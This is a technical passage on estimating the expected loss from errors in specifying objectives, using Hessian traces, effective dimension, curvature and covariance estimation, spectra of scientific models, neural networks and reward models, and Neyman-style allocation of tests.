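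where Σ here means a sum over i. The last sum is also called the effective dimension, and it takes the place of d in d/(2n). As *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains, each term is close to 1 when the data are much more informative than the prior and close to 0 when they are much less informative. The sum therefore counts the directions that the data determine. Kuzborskij and colleagues call a closely related quantity a "soft" version of rank. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) traces the idea to David MacKay's work in 1992 and applies it to neural networks, where training typically leaves a few large eigenvalues and many near zero.

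The table uses curvatures of 1/i², 100 observations and a prior precision of 1.

| Dimensions | Loss without a prior | Effective dimension | Loss with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 7.6 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 15.1 | 0.076 |

No direction can now have a variance above 1/a, so λ_max(Σ) has a limit again and the original bound applies. The loss is therefore at most tr(H)/(2a), whatever the number of dimensions d. If all the curvatures were 1, tr(H) would equal d, and the prior would not stop the loss from growing with d.

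The effective dimension also grows with the amount of data. With 1,000 dimensions, increasing the number of observations from 100 to 10,000 raises it from 15.1 to 147, because the data determine many more directions. The expected loss falls only about tenfold, from 0.076 to 0.0073.

The prior precision can differ between directions. *Mixed Laplace approximation for marginal posterior and Bayesian inference in error-in-operator model* (2023) gives the general form, in which a matrix replaces the scalar a. Liu and Harchaoui describe an example where all the curvatures are 1 but the prior becomes more precise from each direction to the next. If the precision in the i-th direction is i², the effective dimension with 100 observations is again 15.1, because rescaling the parameters turns this example into the one in the table.

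These figures assume that the prior is right. Combining data with a prior biases the estimate towards the initial guess, and the formula includes this bias, averaged over the values that the prior makes likely. In the direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the bias causes a loss of about 0.00005 if the true value is 1 away from the guess, which is typical under the prior. If the true value is 100 away, the loss is 0.49, more than six times the expected loss for all 1,000 dimensions. Overstating the precision of the prior can make the calculated loss arbitrarily small without improving the outcome.

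#### Fitting noisy data exactly

Sometimes the choice of estimator does some of the work of a prior. Bartlett and colleagues study linear prediction with more parameters than observations, where many sets of parameters fit the data exactly, noise included. They choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, which resembles a prior centred on zero. The noise then adds an expected loss of the order of

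(noise variance) × (k/n + n/R)

where k is the number of steep directions, in a sense that depends on n, and R is the participation ratio of the remaining eigenvalues. The steep directions cost about as much as in ordinary estimation. The rest cost little if R is much larger than n, because the noise then spreads over a great many directions that hardly affect the predictions.

Here, eigenvalues that fall quickly are harmful. For a fixed, infinitely long list of eigenvalues close to a power law, Bartlett and colleagues show that the loss vanishes with more data only if α = 1, with an extra logarithmic factor that makes the sum just finite. With α = 2, too few directions are similarly flat, and the noise ends up in directions that matter for the loss. A spectrum that keeps the loss low when errors have a fixed variance can therefore give a high loss when the fitting method determines where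 the errors go.

### How many directions matter at a given tolerance

Unlike these measures, Plummer's effective dimension takes account of how much loss a person is willing to accept. In the average-case version, the person can represent r directions exactly but must leave the errors in the rest. If the errors have mean zero, the best r directions to represent are those with the largest eigenvalues of S, and the remaining loss is half the sum of the other eigenvalues. The effective dimension is the smallest r that keeps this loss within the person's tolerance.

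For the power laws with 1,000 settings and an error variance of 0.01, this gives:

| α | Total expected loss | Directions needed for a tolerance of 0.01 | Directions needed for a tolerance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 998 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 938 | 994 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 135 | 819 |
| 2 | 0.0082 | 0 | 5 |

At α = 1 the effective rank is only 7.5, but a manufacturer would have to correct 819 directions to bring the loss down to 0.001, because the many small contributions add up to more than that tolerance. At α = 2, the total loss is already below 0.01 and nothing needs correcting.

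Plummer also gives a worst-case version for a decision-maker who acts on approximate beliefs. Let γ_i be Plummer's ratio of curvature to information cost in direction i. If shifts in the decision are limited to an information cost of at most ρ, leaving out direction i can cause a loss of up to ργ_i. Guaranteeing a loss within tolerance ε therefore requires including every direction with ργ_i > ε.

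In one of Plummer's examples, the decision is to estimate the variances of two quantities and their covariance. With suitable weights, γ is 4 for each variance and 1 for the covariance. If ρ = 0.01, the largest possible losses are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. All three directions matter at a tolerance of 0.005, only the variances matter at 0.02, and none matters at 0.05. A common shortcut is to treat the two quantities as independent. This ignores only the covariance, so it is good enough once the tolerance reaches 0.01.

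The worst-case and average-case versions can rank directions differently. Suppose direction A has ten times the γ of direction B, but the typical squared error along A, measured in the same units of information, is a hundredth as large. The worst-case version ranks A higher, although A contributes only a tenth as much as B to the expected loss.

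## Estimating the curvature and the errors

The examples so far take H and Σ as given. In practice, an analyst has to estimate both from whatever is available: a written welfare function, people's choices, a computer model, or several people's attempts to specify the same objective.

### Measuring the curvature

If the welfare function is already written down, differentiating it twice gives H. Suppose a council values x hours of public swimming a week at 80 ln x, and each hour costs 1. Net welfare is highest at 80 hours, where the curvature is 80/80² = 0.0125. Providing 8 hours too many or too few loses about ½ × 0.0125 × 64 = 0.4.

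This result depends heavily on the choice of a logarithm. If the council had valued the hours at 2√(80x), the best number would still be 80, but the curvature would be 0.00625 and the loss from any small error would be half as large. So it is worth comparing the curvature an assumed function implies with the trade-offs people actually make.

Choices and surveys give this information directly. Suppose swimmers say that water 2 degrees too cold is as bad as chlorine 0.5 milligrams per litre too high. Since the loss grows with the square of the displacement, 4h_T = 0.25h_C, so the curvature for chlorine is 16 times the curvature for temperature. If swimmers would also pay £1 a visit to avoid water 2 degrees too cold, then ½h_T × 4 = 1 and h_T = 0.5. Estimating an off-diagonal entry requires a question about both faults at once. A full H has 210 distinct entries for 20 features and 5,050 for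 100.

Asking people how much of one good thing they would give up for a little more of another yields only a ratio of slopes, even if the survey covers a hundred aspects of well-being. Estimating curvature requires asking the same question again from a different starting point and seeing how the answer changes.

#### Finite differences

When it is possible to try outcomes and score them, the curvature in one dimension is approximately

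h ≈ [2W(x\*) − W(x\* + δ) − W(x\* − δ)]/δ²

Taking a step in each direction cancels any slope that remains because the guess for x\* is slightly wrong. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation s, the estimate of h has a standard deviation of √6 s/δ². With s = 0.05, changing the water temperature by half a degree gives a standard deviation of about 0.49, which is as large as the curvature. Changing it by 2 degrees reduces the standard deviation to 0.03.

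When the step δ is large, the finite difference may differ from the curvature at the peak, because the curvature may vary over the interval. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, prove that the finite difference is exactly a weighted average of the curvature between x\* − δ and x\* + δ, with the most weight in the middle. This average is often more useful for estimating expected loss than the curvature at the peak, because if the specification error is always plus or minus δ, the expected loss is exactly ½δ² times the finite difference, whatever the shape of W. A sensible step is therefore about the size of a typical error.

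#### Hessian-vector products

If a computer model calculates W, software can usually calculate its gradient too. The product of the Hessian with any vector v then takes only two gradients:

(Hessian)v ≈ [gradient at (x + εv) − gradient at (x − εv)]/(2ε)

For a welfare function, reversing the sign gives Hv. Computing Hv takes two gradient calculations, however many dimensions there are, and doesn't require storing the whole matrix.

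Choosing the step ε is again a compromise, because the error from changing curvature grows with ε², while the rounding error grows as ε shrinks. Granziol and Juarev recommend a step of roughly 0.001 to 0.01 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, with typical errors on the order of 0.00001. For the coarser 16-bit format common in AI training, the best step is about 0.1, with errors on the order of 0.01. They applied the method to language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

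They also tested a common shortcut, which treats the Hessian H as block-diagonal by ignoring interactions between different parts of a network. In some models the resulting error was about as large as the matrix itself. This matters for the trace formula when specification errors in different parts are correlated. When the specification errors are uncorrelated, the formula uses only the diagonal of H, so ignoring the interactions does no harm if the blocks are accurate.

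### Estimating the trace with random probes

Even with fast Hessian-vector products, working out every entry of H takes d of them. The trace needs far fewer. Hutchinson's method, which dates from 1989, draws a random vector z, or probe, and calculates zᵀHz. By the same step as in the derivation of the expected loss,

E[zᵀHz] = tr(H E[zzᵀ])

If the entries of z are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix, so the average of zᵀHz is tr(H). If the analyst instead draws z with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average is tr(HΣ), and the expected loss is half of that.

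For the school kitchen, H = [[4, 1], [1, 1]]. Probes of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 7, and probes of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give 3, so the average is 5, the trace of H. To include the errors, each probe becomes a simulated error in the order, plus or minus 0.1 tonnes of rice and plus or minus 0.2 tonnes of potatoes. The result is 0.12 when the signs agree and 0.04 when they differ. The average is 0.08 if the signs agree half the time, and 0.10 if they agree three quarters of the time (a correlation of 0.5). Both averages match the traces calculated earlier.

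The number of probes needed depends on how many directions contribute. Results from normal probes with covariance Σ vary as much as actual losses do, so the standard deviation of a single result is again √(2/k) times its mean, where k is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of HΣ. With 1,000 equally important directions, one probe is typically within about 4.5 per cent of the right answer. With one dominant direction, the same accuracy takes about 1,000 probes, so it is better to find that direction and calculate its contribution separately.

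Multiplying each entry of z, again a probe of plus and minus ones, by the matching entry of Hz gives an estimate of the diagonal of H. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the estimate's error when the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent α. With s probes, the variances of the estimated entries add up to at most λ₁²ζ(2α)/s, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and ζ(2α) is the sum 1 + 2^(−2α) + 3^(−2α) and so on. That sum is finite for any α above ½, while the trace of H stays bounded only for α above 1. The diagonal can therefore be easy to estimate accurately even when the loss grows without limit as dimensions are added.

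#### Finding the eigenvalues

The effective rank depends on the largest eigenvalue of H as well as the trace. The usual way to estimate that eigenvalue is the Lanczos algorithm, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by H, turning the vector towards the steep directions. It uses the resulting vectors to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training language models to run at low numerical precision, combines this algorithm with Hutchinson's random probes to estimate the distribution of all the eigenvalues.

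The large eigenvalues are easier to find than their directions. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) studied an image classifier with nine eigenvalues far above the rest, and ten Lanczos steps found all nine reliably. But the directions calculated from 128 images differed by an average angle of 24 degrees from those calculated from 512. An analyst who plans to correct errors along the directions of highest curvature should check whether they stay the same with different data.

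Bar, Mulayoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank*, use a different method to obtain the trace and exact rank of the Hessian H. They add random noise to a network's parameters while gradient descent moves them towards a minimum. With noise of unit size, the average training loss first rises at a rate of ½ tr(H) and eventually levels off at a quarter of the rank. The loss levels off quickly along steep directions and very slowly along nearly flat ones, so in practice a short run gives only the number of steeper directions.

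### Measuring the errors

The simplest way to estimate Σ is to ask the same person for the same specification several times, far enough apart that they don't remember their previous answer. With m answers x_1, …, x_m, the sample covariance is the sum of (x_k − x̄)(x_k − x̄)ᵀ over the answers, divided by m − 1, where x̄ is their average.

Estimating the loss does not require an accurate estimate of every entry of Σ. If the answers are independent, two of them are enough for an unbiased estimate:

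expected loss ≈ ¼(x₁ − x₂)ᵀH(x₁ − x₂)

The factor is a quarter because the difference between two independent answers has twice the covariance of a single answer. One pair gives a noisy estimate when few directions matter, but more pairs improve it.

The largest eigenvalue of Σ is much harder to estimate. If 100 errors are uncorrelated with equal variances, the sample covariance from about 25 answers has a largest eigenvalue roughly nine times too big, because some combination of the errors varies a lot by chance. An analyst who uses that eigenvalue in the bound on the loss will be far too pessimistic.

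#### Disagreement between people

Asking several people can reveal some of the mistakes that one person makes every time, which repeated answers from that person cannot, because a habitual error shows up as a difference from the others' answers. But people can also differ without anyone being wrong. Lane swimmers may want water at 26 degrees and parents of toddlers may want 31, and both groups may be right about what suits them. Their disagreement belongs in Σ only if the council is looking for a single best temperature and using one of these people's answers to find it.

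Disagreement between experts does not reveal a bias they all share. Suppose five pool managers rely on the same out-of-date guidance and recommend 26.5, 27, 27, 27 and 27.5 degrees, when 29 would be best. The sample variance is 0.125, so with h_T = 0.5 the expected loss calculated from their disagreement is about £0.03 a visit. The shared bias of 2 degrees adds £1 a visit, over 30 times as much. Consulting more managers who rely on the same guidance would not reveal this bias.

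Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the group, such as the swimmers' own answers or results from sessions run at a different temperature. If an analyst knows only that the bias has length at most β, it contributes at most ½λ_max(H)β² to the loss. With h_T = 0.5, a temperature bias of up to 3 degrees could add up to £2.25.

#### The covariance of a fitted preference model

Often nobody writes the weights down, and an analyst infers them from choices between pairs of options. A common model assumes that the probability of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀz)), where z lists the differences between the two options' features and w is the list of weights. Let p be the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice a person actually made. The covariance of the estimated weights takes four steps:

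1. Fit w by maximum likelihood to n choices.
2. Average p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the choices. This is the curvature F of the average log-probability.
3. Average (1 − p)²zzᵀ. This is the covariance G of the slopes.
4. Calculate Σ_g = F⁻¹GF⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call the result a sandwich covariance because G sits between two copies of F⁻¹. If w gives the marginal values of the features and the rest of the objective is correct, the rule for weight errors gives an expected loss of ½ tr(H⁻¹Σ_g).

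Suppose 100 answers compare a warmer pool with a cooler one, and 80 prefer the warmer. The estimated weight on warmth is ln 4, or 1.39, and F and G are both 0.16. The variance is 1/(100 × 0.16) = 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25. But if the 100 answers came from ten people who each gave the same answer ten times, only ten answers were independent. The analyst should then add up each person's slopes before calculating the covariance. This makes G and the expected loss ten times as large, and raises the standard deviation to 0.79.

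Calculating F⁻¹ directly may be impractical for a model with many weights. Fisher and colleagues study the influence function, which measures how much one extra observation would shift the fitted parameters. It equals −F⁻¹ times that observation's slope, and a computer can find it using repeated Hessian-vector products. The sandwich covariance is the covariance of these influences divided by n. Fisher and colleagues' accuracy guarantee requires more data when the smallest eigenvalue of F is lower, so the estimated covariance is least reliable in directions where the choices reveal little about the weights.

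The sandwich covariance allows for the possibility that the model may describe the choices badly, but it measures only how much the fitted weights would vary between samples. If people habitually choose the option at the top of the page, the fitted weights converge to the wrong values as the sample grows, while the sandwich covariance shrinks towards zero.

### When the covariance is unknown

When there is no time to ask anyone twice, the analyst can use the bound from the previous section, ½λ_max(Σ) tr(H), and set λ_max(Σ) to the largest value that seems plausible.

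If d errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, with ρ not negative, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is σ²(1 + (d − 1)ρ). Suppose there are 20 features, each error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and tr(H) is 12. If the errors are uncorrelated, the largest eigenvalue is 0.01 and the bound is 0.06. If every correlation is 0.3, the eigenvalue is 0.067 and the bound is 0.4. The eigenvalue cannot exceed the sum of the variances, which is 0.2 here, so the bound cannot exceed 1.2 whatever the correlations.

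An analyst who knows H and can put a standard deviation on each error can often do better by using

expected loss ≤ ½ × the sum of |H_ij|σ_iσ_j over all i and j

For the school kitchen this gives 0.06, the loss when the errors in rice and potatoes are perfectly correlated. If H is diagonal, it gives the exact loss. Neither bound covers bias, which the analyst has to add separately.

### Spectra of scientific models

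Most published measurements of Hessians come from outside welfare economics. The best known concern "sloppy" models, whose behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes in cells, such as circadian rhythms and metabolism, with about ten to more than 200 parameters each. They moved the parameters from their published values and averaged the squared changes in the predicted quantities of each molecule over time. In all but one model, the eigenvalues of this average's Hessian spanned a factor of more than a million. The eigenvalues were also roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between important and unimportant directions.

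Such a spectrum has a low effective rank, but the rank grows as eigenvalues are added over the same range. If 48 eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a log scale over a factor of a million, the effective rank is 3.9. With 200 eigenvalues it is about 15, and with 1,000 it is about 73. A wide range of eigenvalues therefore does not by itself keep the loss bounded as parameters are added, because the number of steep directions can grow along with the number of flat ones.

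The expected loss depends on the errors as much as on the spectrum. One of the 17 models has 48 parameters, fitted to 68 data points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model's predictions were precise enough to be useful. Fitting had left large errors only along directions that hardly affected the model's behaviour. Gutenkunst and colleagues contrast this with measuring each parameter separately, all to the same precision. The errors are then equally large in every direction, and the steepest direction determines how precise the measurements have to be. People who write an objective one number at a time are closer to this second case.

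#### Whether sloppiness belongs to the model

Later work largely confirmed the wide spectra but questioned their cause. *Benchmark problems for dynamic modeling of intracellular processes* calculated the spectra of 20 models with real experimental data. The eigenvalues spanned more than six orders of magnitude in 19 of the models, and more than 15 orders in most of those. In the remaining model they spanned only 2.13 orders, which the paper attributes to the design of the experiment. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) started from random matrices with a narrow spectrum and found that adding the correlations typical of densely sampled measurements gradually widened it.

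If the experiment causes the flat directions, a better experiment should remove them. *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations* describes a study in which Apgar and colleagues simulated a set of complementary experiments on the 48-parameter model and recovered every parameter to within 10 per cent, but they needed considerably more data than biologists usually have. Some models are not sloppy to begin with. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives the example of fitting a plane to data, where the eigenvalues are all about the same size.

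In *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy*, Kumar, Parimi and colleagues (2026) study a model of an electrical generator with 11 parameters, whose eigenvalues span 11 orders of magnitude and give an effective rank of about 1.1. When the data cover the period from 3 to 5 seconds after a disturbance, the generator's inertia is one of the two parameters with the least effect, because the rotor stops swinging within about a second, before these data begin. With data from the first two seconds, the inertia becomes the best-determined parameter. Given the accuracy of real instruments, the late data determine five parameters and the early data determine nine.

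A survey of welfare could go wrong in the same way. Residents asked about a new bus timetable in its first week may seem indifferent to how reliable the buses are in winter because they have not yet used the timetable in winter.

A more basic reason for caution about using sloppy models as evidence on welfare is that their wide spectrum shows that errors in a model's parameters can have very unequal effects on outcomes, not that people care about some outcomes much more than others. Gutenkunst and colleagues score a change in behaviour by adding up squared deviations, after scaling each molecule by its maximum. The curvature H is therefore the same in every direction of the scaled outcomes, and the wide spectrum of JᵀHJ comes entirely from J, the matrix that describes how outcomes respond to parameters.

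### Spectra of neural networks

Researchers have often measured the Hessian of the training loss for neural networks, which have far more parameters. Early work found a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) instead reports that the eigenvalues of a trained network's Gauss-Newton matrix decay exponentially. This matrix is a version of the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the network itself.

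The difference matters because many small eigenvalues can add up. In *Hessian Surgery*, the largest eigenvalue was about 62,000 times the typical small one. Ten million directions with that typical value would raise the effective rank above 160, even though a plot of the spectrum showed only nine large eigenvalues.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured unusually small eigenvalues, down to about a millionth of the largest. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps at several stages of training. The spectrum often began with a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as there were tokens in the model's vocabulary. The rest followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The exponent did not depend on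 the number of examples in each training step.

Both exponents are below 1, so under a power law the trace would grow without bound as dimensions are added. For a pure power law with 150 million eigenvalues, the effective rank would be about 29 at an exponent of 0.96 and about 2,100 at 0.65. These figures are illustrations, since the real spectrum starts with a group of large eigenvalues that a pure power law leaves out. At 0.65, about three fifths of the trace would come from eigenvalues after the ten-millionth, beyond the range where Meterez and colleagues compared the tails, so a measurement covering six orders of magnitude can still miss most of the trace.

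The network's Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so the parameters were not at a minimum of the training loss. H as used in this report must have no negative eigenvalues. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, point out that a network's eigenvalues also depend on how it is parameterized, much as the kitchen's depended on its units. The Gauss-Newton matrix has the form JᵀHJ, where H is here the curvature of the training loss in the network's outputs, so a low effective rank may again reflect J. These spectra would be directly relevant if the specification errors were random changes to a network's parameters and welfare were its training loss, but they provide little information about errors in a written objective.

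### Low-rank models of human preferences

Reward models come closer to human values. Developers train them on people's choices between a language model's responses, then use their scores to train the language model further. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represents each person's reward as a weighted average of a few shared reward functions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, this model predicted 71.0 per cent of choices correctly with fewer than four training examples per person on average. A single reward function fitted to everyone predicted 62.5 per cent correctly.

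Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for such shared functions without training new ones. They took 550,000 pairs of responses, represented each response as a list of numbers from inside an existing model, and subtracted the rejected response from the preferred one. They found the directions in which these differences varied most. For a model with 2,048 directions, adapting the directions' weights to a few examples of a new preference raised accuracy on one test from 71 to 90 per cent, and using more than about 100 directions added little. One hundred random directions reached 85 per cent, so part of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from.

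Bose and colleagues measured how people differ from one another, so their results aren't evidence that human values have a low effective rank. If everyone had exactly the same preferences, their method would need only one reward function, and that function could still curve sharply in every direction. Suppose each swimmer's welfare has a curvature of 1 in each of 20 features of a pool, and the swimmers disagree only about the best temperature. One number per swimmer describes all their differences, yet each swimmer's H has an effective rank of 20. Conversely, if 20 swimmers each care about only one feature, and each about a different one, then each has an H of effective rank 1, but describing the whole group takes 20 reward functions, and the H for their combined welfare has an effective rank of 20.

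Luo and colleagues instead measured how much the responses that people compared varied. A feature that hardly varied in the data will have a small eigenvalue even if people care about it a lot. Their reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a response, so its second derivative with respect to those numbers is zero. Any curvature has to come from how the numbers depend on the response.

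A reward model could still help to estimate H if the outcome were a list of continuous quantities, such as the temperature, chlorine level and opening hours in a proposal for a pool. An analyst could vary those quantities around the best proposal and apply random probes to the resulting scores to estimate the trace of the model's curvature. The accuracy of this estimate for the curvature of welfare would depend on whether the model had been trained on enough proposals near the best one.

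## Choosing which dimensions to specify more precisely

An analyst with rough values for the curvature and the errors can also use the trace formula to find where extra care would reduce the loss most. The bread manufacturer split its test bakes equally among the settings of a recipe. An equal split is rarely best, because an error in the salt may ruin a loaf while an equally large error in the proving time goes unnoticed.

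### Splitting a fixed number of tests

Suppose each test of setting i has error variance s_i², and the manufacturer averages n_i independent tests of it, so that the variance of the average is s_i²/n_i. Since separate tests have unrelated errors, Σ is diagonal and only the diagonal entries h_i of H matter:

expected loss ≈ ½(h₁s₁²/n₁ + … + h_ds_d²/n_d)

The manufacturer can afford N tests in total. One more test of setting i reduces the loss by about ½h_is_i²/n_i². If this saving were larger for salt than for water, moving a test from water to salt would reduce the total loss. At the best split the savings are therefore equal, which makes n_i proportional to s_i√h_i:

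n_i = N × s_i√h_i / (s₁√h₁ + … + s_d√h_d)

Substituting this into the loss gives

expected loss ≈ (s₁√h₁ + … + s_d√h_d)²/(2N)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same square-root rule for minimizing any sum of terms a_i/n_i when the n_i have a fixed total. Survey statisticians have used the rule since 1934, when Jerzy Neyman worked out how many people to sample from each group in a population. His answer, as given in Wright's *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (2016), was to sample each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Here √h_i takes the place of the group's size.

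Suppose the recipe has four settings, with a curvature of 100 for salt and 1 for water, yeast and proving time, and every s_i is 1. The sum of the s_i√h_i is 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13, so the expected loss is 169/(2N). With an equal split it is 412/(2N). For 1,300 tests:

| Split | Tests of salt | Tests of each other setting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 325 | 325 | 0.158 |
| In proportion to √h | 1,000 | 100 | 0.065 |
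| In proportion to h | 1,262 | 13 | 0.158 |

Splitting the tests in proportion to curvature is no better than splitting them equally, because it gives salt so many tests that the other three settings cause three quarters of the loss. Whatever the values of h_i and s_i, a split in proportion to h_is_i² has the same expected loss as an equal one.

Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) make the same comparison for experiments with several treatments in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*. In the present notation, the loss from an equal split is 1 + v² times the lowest possible loss, where v is the standard deviation of the s_i√h_i divided by their mean. This factor is 2.4 for the four settings. It is 1 if all the s_i√h_i are equal, and it cannot exceed d.

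Splitting tests unequally helps most when there are many settings that differ widely in importance. With 100 settings, curvatures of 1/i² and 1,000 tests, it reduces the expected loss from 0.082 to 0.013. But even with the best split, the loss can grow without bound as settings are added, even if the effective rank stays bounded. If h_i = i^(−α), the trace of H converges when α is greater than 1, but the sum of the √h_i converges only when α is greater than 2.

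#### Whole tests and unequal costs

The formula usually gives fractions. With ten tests, it assigns 7.7 to salt and 0.77 to each of the others. Wright shows that rounding does not always give the best whole numbers and describes a simple method that does. Adapted to this problem, the method gives every setting one test, then assigns each further test to the setting where it reduces expected loss most. Going from m − 1 tests to m reduces expected loss by ½h_is_i²/(m(m − 1)). With ten tests, salt gets seven and each of the others gets one. Salt would reach 14 tests before any other setting received a second.

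Tests may also differ in price. If a test of setting i costs c_i, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) gives a version of Neyman's rule in which n_i is proportional to s_i√(h_i/c_i). If salt tests become four times as expensive, the manufacturer should run half as many of them relative to the other tests, which doubles the relative spending on salt tests.

#### When the errors are in the weights

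Suppose the manufacturer instead measures each ingredient's marginal value and lets an optimiser choose the amounts. The tests then reduce errors in the weights. An error of g in a weight causes a loss of g²/2h, so n_i should be proportional to s_i/√h_i. For curvatures of 100, 1, 1 and 1, the steep setting should get only about 3 per cent of the tests. Using the rule for target errors here would give an expected loss of 39/(2N), more than three times the 12/(2N) from an equal split. An analyst who is not sure which kind of error the tests reduce should therefore split them equally.

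#### How accurate the inputs have to be

The best split is itself a smooth optimum, so a small mistake in it raises the loss only slightly. If the manufacturer thinks the curvature for salt is 25 when it is 100, the loss is 184/(2N) instead of 169/(2N), an increase of 9 per cent. Guessing 400 gives the same increase. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, from Statistics Canada, proves that compromises between Neyman's split and one based only on group size have a similar flat region.

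With two settings, departing from an equal split often gains little. According to *When and How to Pilot* (2026), dividing an experiment equally between two groups raises the variance 4 per cent above its minimum if one group's standard deviation is 1.5 times the other's, and 11 per cent if it is twice the other's. For two settings with equal s_i, expected loss rises by the same percentages when one curvature is 2.25 or 4 times the other.

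If the manufacturer does not know the s_i, it can test every setting a few times, estimate the s_i from the results, and use the rule to allocate the remaining tests. Lin and colleagues show that such a two-stage plan can beat an equal split even with modest numbers of tests, provided the variances differ and the first stage is informative enough.

### Leaving a dimension at its default

A setting that nobody specifies may simply stay at its default, such as last year's value, which is a distance m_i from the best one. As with the bakery's rye, specifying it with error variance σ_i² pays when

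σ_i² < m_i²

Curvature multiplies the squared error of both the default and the estimate, so it cancels when their losses are compared. Even an important setting is better left at its default when the new estimate is less accurate. If last year's salt was off by 1 and the new estimate is typically off by 2, specifying the salt quadruples the loss, and the increase is larger when the curvature is higher.

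Nobody knows m_i exactly, because anyone who did would need only its sign to correct the default. In practice, m_i² has to be an average over similar cases, such as the mean squared miss of last year's values for settings the manufacturer has since tested thoroughly.

Curvature matters again once specifying has a cost. If it takes effort worth c_i in units of welfare, it pays only when

½h_i(m_i² − σ_i²) > c_i

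With m_i = 1 and σ_i = 0.5, specifying a setting reduces the expected loss by 0.375h_i, which is 37.5 for salt and 0.375 for each of the others. If specifying a setting costs 1, the manufacturer should specify only the salt.

Testing one setting often takes tests away from others. At the best split, each test is worth ½h_is_i²/n_i², so the n_i tests of a setting are together worth ½h_is_i²/n_i, which equals the loss that remains after testing it. A setting near the margin is therefore worth including only if testing brings its error variance below m_i²/2, rather than just below m_i².

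If every default is off by 1 in the recipe with 1,000 settings, curvatures of 1/i² and 1,000 tests, testing each setting once gives an expected loss of 0.82, the same as leaving all of them at their defaults. If the manufacturer uses the square-root rule to divide the tests among only the 97 steepest settings and leaves the rest at their defaults, the expected loss is 0.018. The least steep of the 97 gets two tests.

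These comparisons treat each dimension separately. If H has off-diagonal entries and the errors in the defaults are correlated, improving one default can increase the loss, as correcting one forecast did in Theil's example.

### Adjusting part of the way

The manufacturer can also set a value between the default and the estimate. Suppose it moves a fraction k of the way towards the estimate. The resulting displacement contains k times the estimate's error and (1 − k) times the default's miss. If the two are unrelated and the estimate is right on average, the mean squared displacement is

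k²σ_i² + (1 − k)²m_i²

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives kσ_i² = (1 − k)m_i², so the best fraction is

k = m_i²/(m_i² + σ_i²)

and the mean squared displacement becomes m_i²σ_i²/(m_i² + σ_i²). This is never worse than keeping the default or using the estimate as it stands, because those are the cases k = 0 and k = 1. The curvature cancels here too. With related errors in several dimensions, the fraction becomes the matrix M(M + Σ)⁻¹, where M contains the mean products of the defaults' misses, and H still drops out.

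For example, suppose last year's proving time was 60 minutes, such defaults are typically off by 10 minutes, and new tests give an estimate of 75 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. The best compromise moves 100/125 = 0.8 of the way from the default to the estimate, which gives 72 minutes. The mean squared displacement is 100 for the default, 25 for the estimate and 20 for the compromise.

The guarantee depends on correctly judging how far off the default is likely to be. If defaults are typically off by only 3 minutes, moving 0.8 of the way to the baker's estimate gives a mean squared displacement of 16.4, against 9 for keeping the default. The estimate must also be independent of the default. A baker who remembers last year's recipe may already have moved the estimate towards 60 minutes, and adjusting it again would count the default twice.

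Partial adjustment also changes how the manufacturer should split its tests. With n_i tests, the mean squared displacement is s_i²/(n_i + s_i²/m_i²), so a default is equivalent to s_i²/m_i² tests already done. Among the settings that get any tests, n_i + s_i²/m_i² should be proportional to s_i√h_i. If fractions of a test are allowed, about 204 settings in the recipe with 1,000 settings now get some testing, and the expected loss falls from 0.018 to 0.016.

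### Gabaix's model of sparse attention

Gabaix uses the same trade-off to work out which of the many factors in a decision a person will ignore. The person responds to k_ix_i instead of x_i, where x_i is the factor's deviation from its default and k_i, between 0 and 1, is the attention paid to it. (Gabaix writes attention as m_i.) In the version Gabaix recommends, the person first chooses the levels of attention that minimise

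½ × the sum over i and j of (1 − k_i)Λ_ij(1 − k_j) + κ × the sum of the k_i

and then takes the action that would be best if the perceived factors were the true ones. The first term is the expected loss from inattention and the second is the cost of attention, with κ as its price. The loss matrix is

Λ_ij = −σ_ij a_i u_aa a_j

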